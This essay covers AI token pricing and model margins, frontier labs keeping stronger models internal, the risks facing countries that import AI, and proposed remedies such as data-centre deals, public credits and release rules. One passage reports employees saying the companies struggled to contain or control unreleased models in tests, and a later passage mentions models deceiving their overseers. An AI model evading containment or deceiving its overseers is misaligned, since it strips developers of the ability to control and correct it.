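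### The case for cheap and plentiful AI

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans expects the present shortage to ease and AI models to become a low-margin commodity. The price of a token lies between what it costs the seller and what the work is worth to the buyer. Evans asks four questions about where that price will settle.

The first is how many people will pay for the best model when a cheaper one would do. So far they are a minority of users, though some of them spend a great deal.

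Evans also asks whether the best models will keep improving, and keep needing more computation, faster than costs fall. They did in 2026. If progress slowed, cheap models would catch up, and sellers could no longer charge much more for their flagship models.

A third question is whether several companies will keep making similar models. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI charged the same for their flagships and Google charged half as much, so no company had a monopoly. Evans points out that Meta and Elon Musk's AI company had gone from nowhere to the leaderboards in six months.

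Finally, Evans asks how the value is divided between the company that makes the model and those that build products on it. A model company can refuse to supply a competitor's product. The investor Tunguz reports that OpenAI ended Cursor's API access on November 12, after SpaceX, which has its own AI models, bought Cursor. But OpenAI's models had handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, and Anthropic increased its supply to Cursor the same day. When several companies sell similar models, one company's refusal does limited damage.

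Evans puts the gross margin on serving models at 40 to 50 percent, after server costs but before training costs. At a 45 percent margin, output priced at $40 per million tokens costs $22 to serve. Competition could therefore nearly halve the price before sellers lost money on each token, but at that price they would have nothing left to pay for training the next model. Any further fall would have to come from cheaper computation.

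Mobile data is Evans's main precedent. Traffic grew enormously over twenty years and networks had to keep buying equipment, but the companies that benefited most made phones and apps. In chip manufacturing, by contrast, the cost of an advanced factory doubled about every four years until only TSMC remained at the leading edge. Evans doesn't claim that either comparison can predict what will happen to AI.

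Evans and Leicht disagree less than they seem to. Competition can lower the price of every model on sale, as Evans expects, and still leave people without access to models that companies keep to themselves or governments restrict. Evans acknowledges that export controls could expand and that China might regulate open-weight models.

Access to cheap substitutes may also narrow. According to Tunguz, Z.ai released the weights of its flagship GLM-5.3 on condition that hosting companies with more than $10 billion in revenue pass a security review before selling it. Smaller hosts don't face the review, so for now the condition probably reduces competition more than it reduces access.

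### Models that companies keep for themselves

In August, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was stronger than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company described it as one of many experimental versions it never meant to sell. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for programming, agent tasks and generating data. Anthropic said Model 2 was a noticeable improvement but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Model 2 alone was not evidence of a large gap between the models available to staff and those available to customers.

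By November the gap seems to have been much wider. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

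Anonymous accounts can't establish the size of the gap, but some results are public.

OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Existing models stay on sale, but the pause could reverse the trend towards shorter waits.

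Customers could not buy one of these models even at ten times the price of Fable, because the company isn't selling it. But using the model internally can reduce revenue, since the same chips could serve paying customers. SemiAnalysis roughly estimates revenue at $108 million per megawatt, so a company that used 10 megawatts for internal work would forgo about $1.1 billion if enough customers were waiting. If the company expects faster research to be worth more than that, it has a commercial reason to reserve the model for internal use, even if the model is harmless.

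The company and its researchers benefit first. Outsiders benefit from what the company chooses to share, such as a proof that anyone can read or a better model later. Someone with a problem that doesn't interest the company gets nothing. Mills describes a compromise in which companies could offer products for business, science or mathematics without releasing the model. A laboratory could then buy help with the questions the seller chose to support.

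In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap in access to the best models to grow. A three-month delay in release matters more as progress speeds up. Preparing a release also takes work on filters, interfaces and legal questions that does not speed up research. Patel thinks a company that expects to reach superintelligence first will care less and less about today's sales.

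### Countries that buy AI from abroad

Leicht distinguishes three risks for a country that imports AI. The seller may overcharge, the seller may cut supply when computing power is short, or the seller or its government may stop supply altogether. A country can't stockpile AI as it can oil, but it can buy from several companies. This protects it against overcharging, but less well against a general shortage and hardly at all against an American order that covers all of them.

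Importers faced the third risk in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes the episode and calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open-weight alternatives the "frontier premium." When the gap is small, losing access is a nuisance. When it is large and progress is fast, the United States has both more power over importers and more reason to use it.

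Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model the risk of overcharging at its most extreme, with a single foreign company supplying a small country's AI. The seller charges each firm an access fee, φ, and a usage fee for each unit the firm produces. If the usage fee is too high, firms go back to the old technology. The highest fee that keeps them using AI is

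c × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − s.

Here c is the cost of producing a unit the old way at current wages, s is the cost of the skilled labour still needed per unit with AI, and F is each firm's domestic fixed cost. σ measures how readily customers switch between firms.

Suppose c is $10, s is $2, F is $64,000 and σ is 3. With no access fee, the seller can charge up to $8 a unit. With an access fee of $36,000, it can charge at most $10 × √0.64 − $2, or $6. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $6, the seller can add a $36,000 access fee and firms will still use AI. But at a given national income, the country can then support only 64 percent as many firms, so customers have less choice. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that regulators need to control both fees.

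In the model, workers can also lose twice. When AI arrives, firms stop employing unskilled workers, who crowd into other jobs and push down wages there. If the seller later raises its fee to just below the level at which firms would stop using AI, the jobs don't return, but goods become more expensive. Because the fees go abroad, national income can fall even though production has become more efficient.

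These results are possibilities, not forecasts. In 2026 importers could choose among at least three leading companies and many open-weight models, so the market was far from a monopoly. The results become more relevant as the frontier premium grows, because a cheap alternative that can't do the work doesn't limit what a seller can charge.

### What the remedies would cost, and whom they would reach

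Leicht's simplest remedy is to build more data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts spending by America's largest technology companies in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP, and worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion. The companies bear most of the cost and hope to recover it from customers. More chips should mean looser limits and lower prices, unless the companies use them all for training.

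Few of these data centres will be in poor countries. The World Bank found that low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, while high-income countries had 77 percent. But computing power is easy to trade across borders, so a user in a poor country can use chips elsewhere if they can pay and the seller is allowed to serve them.

Leicht also proposes that countries host data centres in return for guaranteed access. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that researches careers, Leicht said a large data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could offer about a gigawatt within one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use about $700 million of electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour, so a 25 percent discount would cost the host about $175 million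 a year. The AI company or its partners would pay for the chips.

If the company broke its promise, the host could cut the power. The guarantee is weaker against an order from Washington, because an American company has to obey American law wherever its chips are. Leicht hopes that companies with billions invested abroad would lobby against such an order. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) notes that a bill passed by the US House of Representatives in January would let the Commerce Department license remote access to American technology.

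Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that Europe would be giving American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for deeper dependence on them. This objection is strongest where the subsidy is large and the guarantee of access can't be enforced. A country that has surplus electricity and wanted data centres anyway would risk less by asking for access in return. Only countries with electricity and land to offer can make such a deal.

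A group of allied democracies could instead build its own frontier models. Reed reports Leicht's estimate that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of what the American companies are spending in 2026, so the group might pay the full sum and still fall behind. Leicht also suggests a cheaper precaution, which is to keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback. Its models would be weaker, but the allies could still use them after a cut-off.

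Public credits would reach researchers who can't afford flagship models. Giving 100,000 researchers $1,000 each per year would cost $100 million annually at list prices, enough for each to run about 37 deep programming tasks on Fable 5.2. If the sellers' gross margin is 45 percent, a government that negotiated a price near the serving cost might pay about $55 million. During a shortage of computing power, though, credits would partly shift it from other customers to researchers. Credits also can't buy access to an unreleased model or replace a security check.

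Rules on fair access would cost governments little money and could help qualified people who lack connections. In September, the White House had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen it while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help small firms and foreign agencies in particular. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives asked for clear rules, although the startup founder Siméon Campos warned that companies could game any benchmarks written into them.

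Patel would go further and forbid a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. The public version could still refuse dangerous requests, as Fable does. Patel argues that a model too unreliable for the public is also too unreliable to build the next one. The argument is persuasive for the risk that a model deceives its overseers, but less so for criminal misuse, since a company's own researchers are not trying to build weapons with the model.

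The rule would reach everyone who can pay, but it would slow research and divert chips to customers. It would also need to address price, because a company could otherwise comply by offering the model at $10,000 per million tokens and serving almost nobody. Requiring a minimum amount of computing power for outside customers would prevent this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a related requirement as one way to enforce a temporary pause, under which companies would have to use all their computing power to run models and none to train them.
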